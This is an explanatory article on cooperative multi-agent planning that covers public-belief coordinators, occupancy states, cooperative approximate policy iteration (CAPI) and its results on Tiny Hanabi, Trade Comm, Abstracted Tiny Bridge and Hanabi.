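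The coordinator needs fewer evaluations because it can solve the case for each public signal separately. What the agents would do after a public 0 has no effect on their payoff after a public 1. If the public signal had ten possible values, there would be about a trillion joint policies, but the coordinator would need only 160 evaluations.

### Keeping a public belief

In a longer game, the coordinator also has to remember what it has learned. Let $x$ stand for everything it can't see, which is the state of the world and all the agents' private information. Its public belief $b(x)$ gives the probability of each possibility. Write $\Gamma$ for the prescriptions it issues and $\Gamma(x)$ for the joint action they produce if $x$ is the true situation. After the agents act, everyone sees a public observation $o$, and the coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

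$$b'(x')=\frac{\sum_x b(x)\,P(x',o\mid x,\Gamma(x))}{\sum_{x,x''} b(x)\,P(x'',o\mid x,\Gamma(x))}.$$

The best prescriptions then follow from an ordinary Bellman equation, with prescriptions in place of actions:

$$V_t(b)=\max_\Gamma\Bigl[\sum_x b(x)R(x,\Gamma(x))+\sum_o P(o\mid b,\Gamma)\,V_{t+1}(b')\Bigr].$$

This is the problem of a single agent that can't see the state, so the planner can again work backwards from the last step.

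In guess the hat, Bob couldn't work backwards because he needed to know Alice's policy. The coordinator knows her policy because it chose her prescription, so it can work out Bob's best choice after each prescription for Alice, compare the average payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5, and tell her to call the game off on tails.

The public belief also captures deductions that public knowledge leaves out. In the game show with the announcement, the hats have four possible colour combinations. The announcement rules out the one with no red hat. If just one hat were red, the player wearing it would see no red hat and would say yes. Two truthful answers of no therefore rule out both combinations with just one red hat. The coordinator is then certain that both hats are red, without computing what Alice knows about what Bob knows.

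### Why an optimal plan for the coordinator is optimal for the team

For every joint policy, the coordinator has a plan with the same average payoff. After any public history, the plan prescribes what each agent's policy would do with each possible private observation. Given the same chance events, the agents then take the same actions as they would under the joint policy.

Any plan for the coordinator can also be turned into a joint policy for the agents. The plan determines the first prescriptions from what is public at the start, and later ones from the earlier prescriptions and what has become public since. Each agent can therefore work out the current prescriptions from the public history, then look up its private observation in its own prescription to find its action. This policy uses only information the agent has. Because plans and joint policies match in both directions, an optimal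 plan for the coordinator gives the agents an optimal joint policy, which is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium.

The agents don't need a real coordinator during play. Each agent can run a copy of the same program and feed it the public observations. If the copies break ties in the same way, they all produce the same prescriptions, and each agent follows the one meant for it. The copies may produce different prescriptions if one agent misses a public observation.

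Alice knows Bob's prescription, so she knows how his action depends on what he has seen. She still doesn't know which action he will take, because she doesn't know what he has seen. They share the same public belief, though their private beliefs about the state may differ.

Nayyar and colleagues also prove that an agent needs only its private information and the public belief to act optimally. It can forget the details of the public history once it has updated the belief. Proving this requires changing both agents' policies together, because a detail that one agent uses can matter to the other. If Bob chooses a room according to the colour of a light that both agents saw at the start, Alice's best response depends on the colour too, even if the colour has nothing else to do with the game.

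The proof requires public information to stay public, because the coordinator couldn't update its belief properly if it forgot past observations. It also requires that the rule for what each agent stores privately not depend on the public history. Otherwise the coordinator would have to track that history as part of the state, and the problem it has to solve would keep growing.

### A card game with a safe answer

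The Tiny Hanabi suite has six small games, which Neil Burch and Nolan Bard designed and Sokota used to compare algorithms. A dealer gives each of two players a private card. Player one acts, player two sees the action and responds, and the game ends. In game E, each player gets one of two equally likely cards and has three actions. The table lists the payoffs for player two's responses a, b and c, in that order.

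| Player one's card and action | Payoffs if player two has card i | Payoffs if player two has card ii |
|---|---|---|
| Card I, action A | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Card I, action B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Card I, action C | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Card II, action A | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Card II, action B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Card II, action C | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |

In the safe joint policy, player one plays B and player two responds with b, whatever their cards, and they always get 8. This is a Nash equilibrium if player two would also respond to A and C with b, because they would get 0 if only player one switched and 4 if only player two did.

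Separate learners have good reason to end up there. Against a partner who responds at random, B averages 5.33, A averages 3.33, and C averages 3.33 with card I and 1.67 with card II. Better responses by player two don't solve the problem while player one still acts at random, because player two then can't learn anything about player one's card from seeing A. Even the best response to A averages only 5.

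But the pair can get 10 every time. Player one plays C with card I and A with card II, so the action reveals the card. After C, player two responds with a if holding card i and c if holding card ii. After A, player two swaps these responses. To get from 8 to 10, both players have to change what they do, and player two's new responses make sense only if player one's actions reveal the card in this way.

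The coordinator finds this joint policy by comparing player one's nine prescriptions, one for each choice of action with card I and with card II. At the start, the four possible pairs of cards each have probability 1/4. Suppose that it prescribes C with card I and A with card II, and everyone then sees C:

| Cards | Before the action | After C, if the prescription was C with I and A with II | After C, if the prescription was C with both |
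|---|---|---|---|
| I and i | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| I and ii | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| II and i | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| II and ii | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The same action leads to different beliefs because the coordinator knows which prescription player one was following. It can now work out the best prescription for player two. There are nine of these as well, one for each choice of response with card i and with card ii. The best ones are worth:

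| Action seen | Player one certainly has card I | Either card is equally likely | Player one certainly has card II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The value of a first-step prescription is the average of what follows from the two cards. For example, A with card I and C with card II is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. All nine values are:

| | Card II: A | Card II: B | Card II: C |
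|---|---|---|---|
| Card I: A | 5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Card I: B | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Card I: C | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The coordinator chooses the prescription worth 10. It values each change in player one's behaviour together with player two's best response, so it never has to pass through a worse joint policy first. It makes 90 evaluations, 81 for player two and 9 for player one, whereas a search through all joint policies would take 6,561.

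The pair can also get stuck at a policy other than the safe one. If player one plays A with card I and B with card II, the pair can get 9, and this can be an equilibrium too. Player two has learned to treat A as a sign of card I. To get 10, player one would have to play A with card II instead, which yields nothing until player two changes its responses too.

### What if the planner sees only the time?

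*Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) also turns a team problem into a single-agent one, but its planner observes nothing during the game except how many steps have passed. At each step, the planner chooses a rule for each agent that assigns an action to every history the agent might have. It tracks an occupancy state, which is the probability of each combination of world state and agents' histories given the rules chosen so far.

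In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents listen in the first step. Each hint is right with probability 0.85, and there are eight combinations of tiger position and hints. The two combinations with two correct hints have probability of about 0.361 each, the four with one correct hint about 0.064 each, and the two with none about 0.011 each. If one agent opens a door instead, the hints carry no information, so all eight combinations have probability 0.125.

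The planner gets no observations that could narrow these possibilities down. The current occupancy state $\xi$ and the chosen rules therefore determine the next one completely:

$$\xi'(s',(\mathbf h,\mathbf a,\mathbf o))=\sum_s \xi(s,\mathbf h)\,P(s',\mathbf o\mid s,\mathbf a),$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the joint action that the rules give for the histories $\mathbf h$. Every other joint action after $\mathbf h$ has probability 0. In this new problem, nothing is hidden from the planner and nothing is left to chance, although each "state" is a long list of probabilities.

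This problem is also easier to search because a plan evaluated for one occupancy state gives a lower bound on the optimal value of every other occupancy state at the same step. The expected payoff of any fixed plan for the rest of the game is an average weighted by the probabilities in the occupancy state, and the optimal value is the highest of these averages. Single-agent planners for hidden states already use this property. Dibangoye and colleagues adapted one of them to create FB-HSVI, one of the planners compared with RS-CPI. FB-HSVI also uses compact descriptions of the histories to avoid treating each one separately. They prove that it stops after a finite time with an optimal joint policy.

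The two methods are the same when the agents have no public observations, as in Dec-Tiger. Nayyar and colleagues note that the public belief then depends only on past prescriptions. When something is public, a planner that sees only the time must decide more at once. In game E, after the prescription of C with card I and A with card II, player two may have either card and may have seen either action. This gives four situations and 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. A coordinator that sees the action chooses among nine prescriptions after C and, separately, among nine after A, so it compares 18.

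In return, the planner that sees only the time can compute the agents' complete policies before play starts, and the agents don't need to update a belief during play. Garrido-Merchán classes both conversions as exact but notes that updating the occupancy state requires the probabilities of all transitions and observations. The occupancy state is therefore mainly useful for planning in a known game. An agent learning the game from experience would first need a model of it.

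### How much does the coordinator help learning?

Sokota and colleagues tested whether the coordinator's advantage carries over to learning. They used Q-learning to choose prescriptions from public beliefs, and compared it with five methods that learn a separate policy or score for each agent. All the methods stored their values in tables, so differences between neural networks could not affect the results. The researchers chose from nine settings for each method and averaged the results over 32 runs.

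| Method | Tiny Hanabi games solved, out of six |
|---|---|
| Q-learning over public beliefs | 6 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 4 |
| Value decomposition | 4 |
| Simplified action decoding | 4 |
| Independent Q-learning | 3 |
| Actor-critic with a central critic | 1 |

These games are tiny. Game E has the most joint policies, 6,561, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. The comparison therefore shows which methods get stuck, but not which would work best in a large game. Q-learning over public beliefs also has the advantage of using the game's rules to compute the beliefs, whereas independent Q-learning needs only the agents' own experience.

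Even so, the failures are striking for games of this size. In an earlier comparison in Sokota's thesis, with 30 runs and a partly different set of methods, game C defeated every method that learned separately for each agent, at every setting. Game C has just two cards and two actions per player, which makes 64 joint policies. If player two always gives the best response, player one's four prescriptions are worth:

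| | Card II: A | Card II: B |
|---|---|---|
| Card I: A | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Card I: B | 2.25 | 2 |

With card I, player one can get 3 by playing B but only 2.5 by playing A. The best joint policy still plays A with card I, so that B can signal card II and raise that card's payoff to 2.5. If player one instead plays B with card I and A with card II, the payoffs are 3 and 1.5. This policy averages 2.25 and is an equilibrium. To move from it to the optimum, player one has to accept a lower payoff with card I to get a higher one with card II, and player two has to reinterpret both actions.

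The thesis also tested two coordinators that had less information. One saw only the time, and the other chose the whole joint policy at once. With well-chosen settings, both solved all six games. With the median setting for each game, the coordinator that used public knowledge still solved all six, while the one that chose everything at once solved five and the one that saw only the time solved four. Sokota attributes the failures to too few training episodes, since these coordinators had no bad local optima to get stuck in. Public knowledge sped up learning, but the coordinators could find the best joint policy without it.

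### The price of planning together

An agent with $m$ actions and $k$ possible private information states has $m^k$ prescriptions, so the number grows exponentially with $k$. The coordinator must choose one prescription for each agent on the team. In game E, player one has three actions and two possible cards, which gives 3² = 9 prescriptions. With ten possible cards there would be 59,049, and with twenty there would be about 3.5 billion.

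How quickly private information becomes public therefore matters a great deal. The table shows what would happen in Dec-Tiger if hints and actions became public after a delay. Each agent in Dec-Tiger has three actions and two possible hints.

| When hints and actions become public | Private hint sequences per agent | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One step late | 2 | 81 |
| Two steps late | 4 | 6,561 |
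| Three steps late | 8 | 43 million |
| Never, at the tenth step | 512 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸⁸ |

These numbers stay the same however long the game lasts if the hints become public after a fixed delay, but the numbers grow at every step if the hints never become public. Using a coordinator simplifies the form of the team's problem, but it can't remove the difficulty that Bernstein and colleagues proved.

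The public belief can also grow unmanageably large, because it includes a probability for every possible history. Sokota points out that this doesn't happen in every game. In some games, such as Texas hold'em poker, players receive all their private information at the start. In Hanabi, old private information becomes public as new private information arrives.

Exact planners based on these ideas have mostly handled games with hundreds of states and fewer than ten actions per agent. For larger games, a planner can compare a sample of the prescriptions instead of all of them, but it may miss the best one.

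## How does cooperative approximate policy iteration work, and what did it solve?

Cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI) plans as the coordinator does, but in games with too many prescriptions to compare them all. The planner scores a sample of prescriptions, acts on the best one it finds, and trains neural networks to improve the next sample. Sokota introduced the method in the 2020 thesis, with a large contribution from Edward Lockhart, and published a conference version with eight co-authors in 2021.

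Deep-learning methods such as the Bayesian action decoder could already play games far too large for exact planners, but failed to find an optimal joint policy even in a game as small as those in the Tiny Hanabi suite. CAPI is an attempt to find optimal joint policies in medium-sized games.

### A trading game

CAPI's first test, Trade Comm, is easy for people. Alice and Bob each privately receive one of 12 items at random. Alice says one of 12 words to Bob, who answers with one of the same 12. Each then secretly requests a trade by naming the item to give and the item to get, so there are 144 possible requests. Both get a payoff of 1 if each asks to swap their own item for the other's, and 0 otherwise.

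If the players agree on a different word for each item, they can announce what they have, request the right trade and get a payoff of 1 every time. But the words start with no meaning, and learners can settle on a code that only partly works.

Suppose Alice uses the same word for apples and bananas and leaves another word unused. When Bob hears the shared word, he guesses apples if he holds one of six particular items and bananas if he holds one of the other six. Alice's apples and bananas each trade successfully half the time, and her other ten items always do, for an average payoff of 11/12. If she switches to the unused word for bananas, her banana trades will always fail unless Bob already understands the word. Bob never hears it, so he has no reason to learn it. To raise the payoff from 11/12 to 1, Alice has to start using the word and Bob has to start understanding it.

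The coordinator can change both at once. If it tells Alice to use the spare word for bananas, the public belief after she says it is that she certainly has bananas, and the best instruction for Bob follows from that. The difficulty is the number of possible instructions. Alice's first prescription assigns one of 12 words to each of 12 items, so there are $12^{12}$, or about 9 trillion, to choose from.

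### One decision, step by step

A prescription vector contains one prescription for each agent who is about to act. At each decision, CAPI's planner does the following:

1. It takes the current public belief $b$ as input.
2. It gets $K$ candidate prescription vectors from its current policy, which gives some vectors a higher probability than others. It can either draw them at random or take the $K$ most likely. Sokota notes that drawing is easier to run in parallel, while taking the most likely is more stable.
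3. It scores each candidate $\Gamma^{(k)}$ by adding the expected reward in this step to the estimated value of what follows:

$$q^{(k)}=\sum_x b(x)R(x,\Gamma^{(k)}(x))+\sum_o P(o\mid b,\Gamma^{(k)})\,\hat v(b^{(k,o)}).$$

4. It picks the candidate with the highest score and acts on it. When exploring, it acts on a random candidate instead.
5. It stores the belief, the best candidate and that candidate's score. At the end of the episode, it trains the policy to make this candidate more likely and the value network $\hat v$ to predict the score, then empties the memory.

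Here $b^{(k,o)}$ is the belief that would follow if the agents used candidate $k$ and everyone then saw the public observation $o$. The planner computes these beliefs, the rewards and the probabilities exactly, so $\hat v$ is the only estimate in the formula.

Choosing the best candidate in step 4 is policy improvement, and training the value network is policy evaluation. Training the policy towards the best candidate preserves the improvement for later episodes. Ordinary policy iteration finishes evaluating a policy before improving it, whereas CAPI does a little of each after every episode. Its value network also learns the score of the best candidate, which may be much better than the score of a typical draw from the policy.

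Suppose the value network is already accurate in a version of Trade Comm with two items and two words. If a candidate gives Alice a different word for each item, both possible next beliefs are worth 1, so the candidate scores 1. If it gives her the same word for both, Bob will have to guess her item, and the candidate scores 1/2, so the planner chooses the candidate with different words.

At the start of training, the value network's estimates are unreliable. The last decision can be scored without them, because the game ends there and the score is just the expected reward. Scores therefore become accurate at the final requests first, and the accuracy spreads back to the words, just as the reward spread back through the corridor.

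In each episode, CAPI follows every public observation that has a positive probability instead of sampling one. In 12-item Trade Comm, that means one decision for Alice's word, up to 12 for Bob's reply and up to 144 for the final requests. An episode without exploration therefore covers every public situation its plan can lead to, and the prescriptions in it form a complete joint policy that the agents can use separately.

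### Storing the belief as two short lists

The value network takes a public belief as input. In Trade Comm, the belief is a probability for each of the 144 pairs of items. In a longer game, it could be a probability for each of millions of histories.

CAPI borrows a compression from DeepStack, a poker program. For each agent, the planner keeps one number per private information state: the probability that the agent's prescriptions so far would have produced the actions everyone saw. Call this number the agent's contribution, $c_i(s_i)$. If $P(s_1,s_2)$ is the probability that the rules of the game give to a pair of private information states, then

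$$b(s_1,s_2)\ \propto\ P(s_1,s_2)\,c_1(s_1)\,c_2(s_2).$$

Suppose Alice says a word that her prescription assigned to items 1 and 4. Her contributions are 1 for those items and 0 for the other ten. Bob hasn't spoken yet, so all 12 of his are 1. Multiplying each of her contributions by each of his leaves 24 possible pairs of items, each with probability 1/24. The planner can therefore store 24 contributions, 12 per player, instead of 144 pair probabilities without losing any information.

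The compression also works when the agents' private information is related, as when two players hold cards from the same deck. The rules determine this relationship, so $P$ accounts for it, and the contributions only have to record what the agents' actions revealed. The value network needs both the public situation and the contributions as input.

### Storing the policy one row at a time

A policy in the coordinator's problem gives a probability to each prescription vector. For the final requests in 12-item Trade Comm, each player's prescription specifies one of 144 requests for each of 12 items. Together the players have

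$$144^{12}\times144^{12}\approx 6\times10^{51}$$

prescription vectors, which no computer could list.

CAPI instead stores a separate set of probabilities for each information state, as the Bayesian action decoder does. One row might give the probability of each request if Alice has apples, and another might do so for bananas. The probability of a whole vector is the product of the relevant entries:

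$$\pi(\Gamma\mid b)=\prod_i\prod_{s_i}\pi_i\bigl(\Gamma_i(s_i)\mid b,s_i\bigr).$$

There are 24 rows with 144 entries each, or 3,456 numbers in total. The planner builds a candidate by drawing one action from each row.

| Decision in 12-item Trade Comm | Prescription vectors | Entries in the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's word | about 9 × 10¹² | 144 |
| Bob's reply | about 9 × 10¹² | 144 |
| Both final requests | about 6 × 10⁵¹ | 3,456 |

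Unlike the belief compression, this one rules out some policies. A policy made of independent rows can't choose randomly between two complete prescriptions without sometimes combining parts of both, for the same reason that the hikers couldn't always match by tossing separate coins.

### Why the rows create traps, and how search gets out

The rows are like agents that share a payoff, so a planner that adjusts them separately can reach a local optimum. For example, in Game C from the Tiny Hanabi suite, player one's best prescription is to play A with card I and B with card II, which is worth 2.5. The reverse is worth 2.25, and changing its action for only one card lowers the value, to 1.75 if player one plays A with both cards or 2 if player one plays B with both.

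Suppose the policy plays B with card I and A with card II, each with probability 0.9. In the row for card I, action B is worth $0.9\cdot2.25+0.1\cdot2=2.225$ on average, and A is worth only 1.825. In the row for card II, A is worth 2.2 and B is worth 2.05. A method that adjusts each row by these averages will strengthen both current choices and end up at 2.25, although swapping both would give 2.5.

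The planner gets trapped only because it stores its probabilities in rows. If it kept a separate probability for each of the four prescriptions, it could move probability straight to the one worth 2.5.

Search avoids this problem by scoring complete candidates. Each row picks its less likely action one time in ten, so one candidate in 100 uses the less likely action in both rows. The planner computes that this candidate is worth 2.5, acts on it, and trains both rows towards it at the same time. The policy only has to produce the right combination occasionally, because the planner uses the scores to choose which candidate to adopt.

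This becomes harder when more rows have to change together. Suppose each of these rows gives its new action a probability of 1% and the other rows stay the same. If two rows must change, a set of 10,000 candidates contains the right one about 63% of the time. If three must change, it contains the right one only 1% of the time. The value network must also score the better candidate above the others, even though that candidate may never have come up in play.

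At the start of training, CAPI's policy is close to random, but it still has a substantial chance of sampling good prescriptions in Trade Comm. About one in 18,600 random prescriptions gives Alice a different word for every item, so 10,000 candidates have a 42% chance of including one. Once the players know each other's items, a random prescription vector contains the right two requests one time in 20,736, which gives a 38% chance of finding them among 10,000. With 15 items and 15 words, these chances fall to 3% and 18%, so the planner depends much more on improving partial successes.

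### How well did it do?

In the 2021 paper, Sokota and colleagues ran CAPI 32 times on the 12-item version of Trade Comm. It found an optimal joint policy in 30 runs, while the methods they compared it with never found one. The thesis used 15 items, which gives 225 possible requests and about $4\times10^{70}$ final prescription vectors. CAPI solved that version in 25 of 32 runs and came close in the other seven.

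Their second game, Abstracted Tiny Bridge, is a small cooperative version of contract bridge. *Available games*, the game list for the OpenSpiel research library, describes Tiny Bridge as bridge with fewer cards and tricks. In the abstracted version, each of two players privately receives one of 12 hands. They then take turns bidding to choose a contract, a commitment to win a certain number of tricks. The payoff depends on the contract, the hand of the player who chose it and the partner's hand.

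A bid in this game gives the partner information about the bidder's hand and also affects which contract the pair ends up with. Fewer contracts remain available as the bidding goes on, so a player may have to choose between describing a hand more precisely and stopping at a contract the pair can make.

| Game | Runs CAPI solved | Runs baselines solved | CAPI's episodes | Baselines' episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
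| Trade Comm, 12 items | 30 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 2,000 | up to 100 million |
| Trade Comm, 15 items | 25 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 2,000 | 50–70 million |
| Abstracted Tiny Bridge | 18 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 100,000 | 10 million |

The bridge game has over 50,000 world states, while Mars Rovers, the largest game in many papers on exact planning for teams, has 256. Agents in Trade Comm and the bridge game also have to invent a code, whereas agents in Mars Rovers do very well even without memory.

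For both games, CAPI used 10,000 candidates per decision and a network with four layers of 256 units. In Trade Comm, a single network produced both the policy and the value, and the planner drew its candidates at random. In the bridge game, the planner stored the policy in a table with one set of rows for each sequence of bids, and took the most likely candidates. During training, it made the probabilities in one randomly chosen row equal before choosing candidates. This let it consider unusual actions for one hand without changing the instructions for the others.

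The same bids can lead to different beliefs, depending on the earlier prescriptions, but the table used to generate candidates doesn't distinguish these cases. As a result, the sample can miss the best prescription. This doesn't affect how the planner ranks the prescriptions in the sample, because it scores them using the correct belief.

CAPI was less reliable in the bridge game than in Trade Comm. Three of its 32 bridge runs did worse than many of the baselines' runs. Sokota attributes this to difficulty training the value network, because values in this game vary with the belief in a more complicated way.

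### What were the baselines stuck on?

The thesis compared CAPI with independent Q-learning and simplified action decoding, in which an agent that explores also announces the action it would otherwise have taken. Both baselines stored their values in tables, which worked better than neural networks in these games. Ordinary independent learners with neural networks failed badly at Trade Comm. Sokota tried 25 settings for each method in Trade Comm and nine in the bridge game.

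Sokota points out that players who don't coordinate at all get only 1/225 in 15-item Trade Comm, since each has to guess the other's item. Even without communicating, players can get 1/15 with the convention of always assuming that they both have the same item. All the methods in the comparison did far better than that, so the baselines must have learned codes that work for many pairs of items.

Simplified action decoding did particularly badly in Trade Comm. Sokota suspects this is because the agents there explore by trying new words. When Alice tries a new word, she needs to find out how Bob responds to it. But if she also tells him which word she would normally have used, he can respond to that one instead, and she learns little about the new word.

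In the bridge game, independent Q-learning's results varied a lot between runs and sometimes fell below 20.32, the payoff of the best known joint policy that needs no coordination. The optimum is close to 21, so a team that fails to solve the game can still come within a few per cent of the best payoff. The gap between methods therefore looks larger when measured by the number of solved runs than by payoff.

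### Is the comparison fair?

CAPI used tens of thousands of times fewer episodes than the baselines in Trade Comm, but each of its episodes involved much more computation. In a baseline's episode, the players receive one pair of items and make four decisions, so 100 million episodes contain 400 million decisions. In 12-item Trade Comm, a CAPI episode covers up to 157 public situations and scores 10,000 candidates in each. The maximum is therefore 1.57 million candidates per episode, or over 3 billion in 2,000 episodes. By this measure, CAPI considered more alternatives than the baselines did, and scoring many of them required computing several new beliefs and running the network on each.

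CAPI also had more information than Q-learning. Its planner needs an exact model of the game to compute beliefs, expected rewards and the probability of each public observation, while Q-learning uses only the rewards and observations from play. The experiment therefore supports using CAPI when a designer has such a model and computes all the agents' policies beforehand, but it gives no evidence that agents without a model could learn as well. Comparing CAPI with other planners that know the rules, such as JESP with random restarts, would show more directly how much the coordinator and the search contribute.

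Sokota scored each run by the best joint policy it found at any point, even if the run ended with a worse one. This scoring suits a designer who can calculate the payoff of every joint policy during training and save the best one. It doesn't show whether training would have stayed at the optimum. All the methods were scored this way, so the scoring doesn't explain why only CAPI solved the games.

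The difference between 30 successes and none is too large to be luck. Zero successes in 32 runs is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 9%, so a baseline might solve one of these games if run often enough. Repetition also helps CAPI, since five runs of the bridge game would all fail less than 2% of the time if each had the observed 18 in 32 chance of success.

### What the approximations cost

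Unlike the exact coordinator, CAPI is not guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy, even though it works on the same problem. The best prescription may not be among the 10,000 candidates, or the value network may rank it below a worse one. Training the network on one belief can also make its estimates for another less accurate.

Taking the highest of many scores adds a further error. Suppose 10,000 candidates are equally good and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.19 too high on average, and the planner will then train the network to predict that inflated score. In practice the effect is smaller because errors on similar candidates are usually correlated. The final requests in Trade Comm avoid this problem because their scores are exact, but a planner in a longer game has to rely on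 the network for more decisions.

Private information limits the size of games the method can handle. Sokota and colleagues chose to prioritize finding optimal joint policies over handling large games, and they acknowledge that this rules out full Hanabi. In the two-player version, each player sees the partner's five cards but not their own, and a starting hand has about nine million possibilities, counting different orders separately. The compressed belief would therefore need about nine million numbers per player. With 20 possible actions, the rows would need 180 million entries per player, and the planner would have to fill in nine million instructions for every candidate it scored.

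*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) also concludes that a table-based search for joint changes is infeasible in games as large as Hanabi. Sokota left open whether any algorithm could both solve medium-sized games as CAPI does and play Hanabi well.

### Later work on the same problem

In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) included Trade Comm, one of CAPI's test games, among the tests of a different method. That method builds up a collection of complete policies by repeatedly adding best responses to the ones it already has. They explain that many learners fail at Trade Comm because they get stuck on suboptimal policies they have already found.

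Heymann and Lanctot (2024), in *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, took a different approach to both games. Their method lets the players use hidden information while they learn, such as the partner's item, but penalises them for relying on it. If $\mu$ is a policy that uses the extra information and $\mathrm{Proj}(\mu)$ is the same policy averaged over everything the player shouldn't know, the players maximise

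$$\mathbb E_\mu[r]-\lambda\,\lVert\mu-\mathrm{Proj}(\mu)\rVert^2.$$

A policy that ignores the extra information incurs no penalty. After each round, the method outputs the averaged policy, which players can follow without seeing any hidden information.

They tested Trade Comm only with two words and two or three items, where their method reached the optimum faster and more often than the same learner without the extra information. In Abstracted Tiny Bridge, their best payoff was 20.76, a little below CAPI's, after only 75 episodes. This episode count isn't comparable with CAPI's 100,000 either, because each round of their method, as they describe it, updates every information state in the game. They say the method's main limitation is that it is local. It therefore takes little computation to get close to the optimum in this game, but CAPI reached it.

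Policy iteration and public beliefs are now also used in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) builds a reduction for these games similar to the coordinator's. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) evaluates a player's policy by the payoff it guarantees against an opponent's best response, then uses that value to choose a better rule for the current step. Because these methods face an opponent instead of a cooperating teammate, CAPI's results are little evidence of how well they will work.

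The most direct criticism comes from CAPI's first author. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) argue that planning from public beliefs is the wrong approach when agents have a lot of private information. The planner has to work out instructions for every private situation an agent might be in, although the agent is in only one. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can have only 1,326 different hands. If the agents have no public information, planning during play means solving the whole game again.

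Their alternative spends the entire search on the acting agent's actual information state. The agent simulates possible continuations to estimate the value $\bar q(a)$ of each action, then adjusts its existing policy:

$$\pi^{\text{new}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,e^{\eta\bar q(a)}.$$

In Hanabi, this matched or beat the best searches based on public beliefs and used about a hundredth of the search time. Its advantage grew with the amount of private information.

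They also prove that if all agents make this adjustment with exact values and a small enough step size $\eta$, the payoff of a common-payoff game never falls. The theorem assumes that every action starts with a positive probability, and the team may still stop at a local optimum. In game C, a team that starts close to the joint policy worth 2.25 will stay near it, because each small adjustment makes the current actions more likely. CAPI can leave that policy because it scores player one's instructions for both cards together. This requires preparing instructions for cards the player doesn't hold, which the newer method avoids.

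## What works when the game is too large for exact planning?

CAPI prepares an instruction for every hand a player might hold, which is infeasible in the card game Hanabi, where there are nine million possible hands. Programs can still play Hanabi almost perfectly. They learn a good joint policy rather than an optimal one, and the strongest programs then improve it during play, one decision at a time.

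### Why Hanabi players have to read intentions

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in every colour. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. A hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and a discard restores one. Each correctly played card scores a point, so a perfect score is 25. The third wrong card ends the game, and under the strict rules the team then scores 0.

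*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, observes that the players can together see the full state. This doesn't make the game easy, because Bernstein and colleagues' hardness proof covers teams with this property.

There are too few tokens to describe every card, so players must infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If Alice tells Bob that his newest card is red, he still doesn't know its number. But if he knows that she gives this hint only when the card is safe to play, he can play it at once. As in guess the hat, what Bob should believe depends on Alice's policy, but this game has about 62 trillion possible pairs of starting hands.

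### A public belief for each card

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method to run the coordinator's calculation in a game this large. The method issues a prescription each turn and updates a public belief when everyone sees the resulting action, but it approximates both steps.

The program stores the belief as a separate list of probabilities for each card position, as if the cards were independent. Two five-card hands with 25 kinds of card then need only 250 numbers. The lists can contradict each other, for example by giving Alice and Bob each a 60% chance of holding the only red 5. The program reduces these contradictions by recalculating each list after subtracting the expected number of copies of each card in other positions. After an action, it draws thousands of hands from the belief and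 checks which of them would have led to that action under the prescription.

A prescription consists of independent rows, one for each hand, as in CAPI. A neural network computes a row only when the program needs it, which avoids writing out nine million instructions. The players also agree on a random seed before the game, so their copies of the program draw the same prescription even while exploring.

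With these approximations, the policy is not guaranteed to improve. It still achieved the best two-player results at the time, averaging 24.17 points if teams keep their points after a third mistake and 23.92 under the strict rules. Training took 16.3 billion steps. The players invented their own conventions. For example, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant "play your newest card", and the partner did so more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of what players learned about their hands came from conventions rather than from card counting or the literal content of hints.

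Yet the method can't solve game E from the Tiny Hanabi suite, where the safe joint policy yields 8 and the best yields 10. Sokota describes this as what the method gives up in order to scale. The training procedure is a more likely cause than inaccurate beliefs, since an exact version averaged only about 9.5 on a game with the same safe and best payoffs. Training strengthens each action according to how well it did alongside everyone's current behaviour, so the rows and the partner's responses can keep each other from changing. CAPI escapes this by scoring thousands of complete prescriptions, which takes too much computation in full Hanabi.

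### When exploration garbles the message

Learning a convention is hard while the players are still experimenting. Suppose Alice has 20 possible actions and chooses at random on a tenth of her turns. Otherwise, she gives a certain hint only in a situation that comes up 1% of the time. When Bob sees the hint, the probability that the situation has really come up is

$$\frac{0.01\,(0.9+0.005)}{0.01\,(0.9+0.005)+0.99\cdot0.005}\approx0.65.$$

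Bob would misread the hint a third of the time, and the team loses one of its three lives when he plays a wrong card. If he learns to ignore the hint, Alice has no reason to give it.

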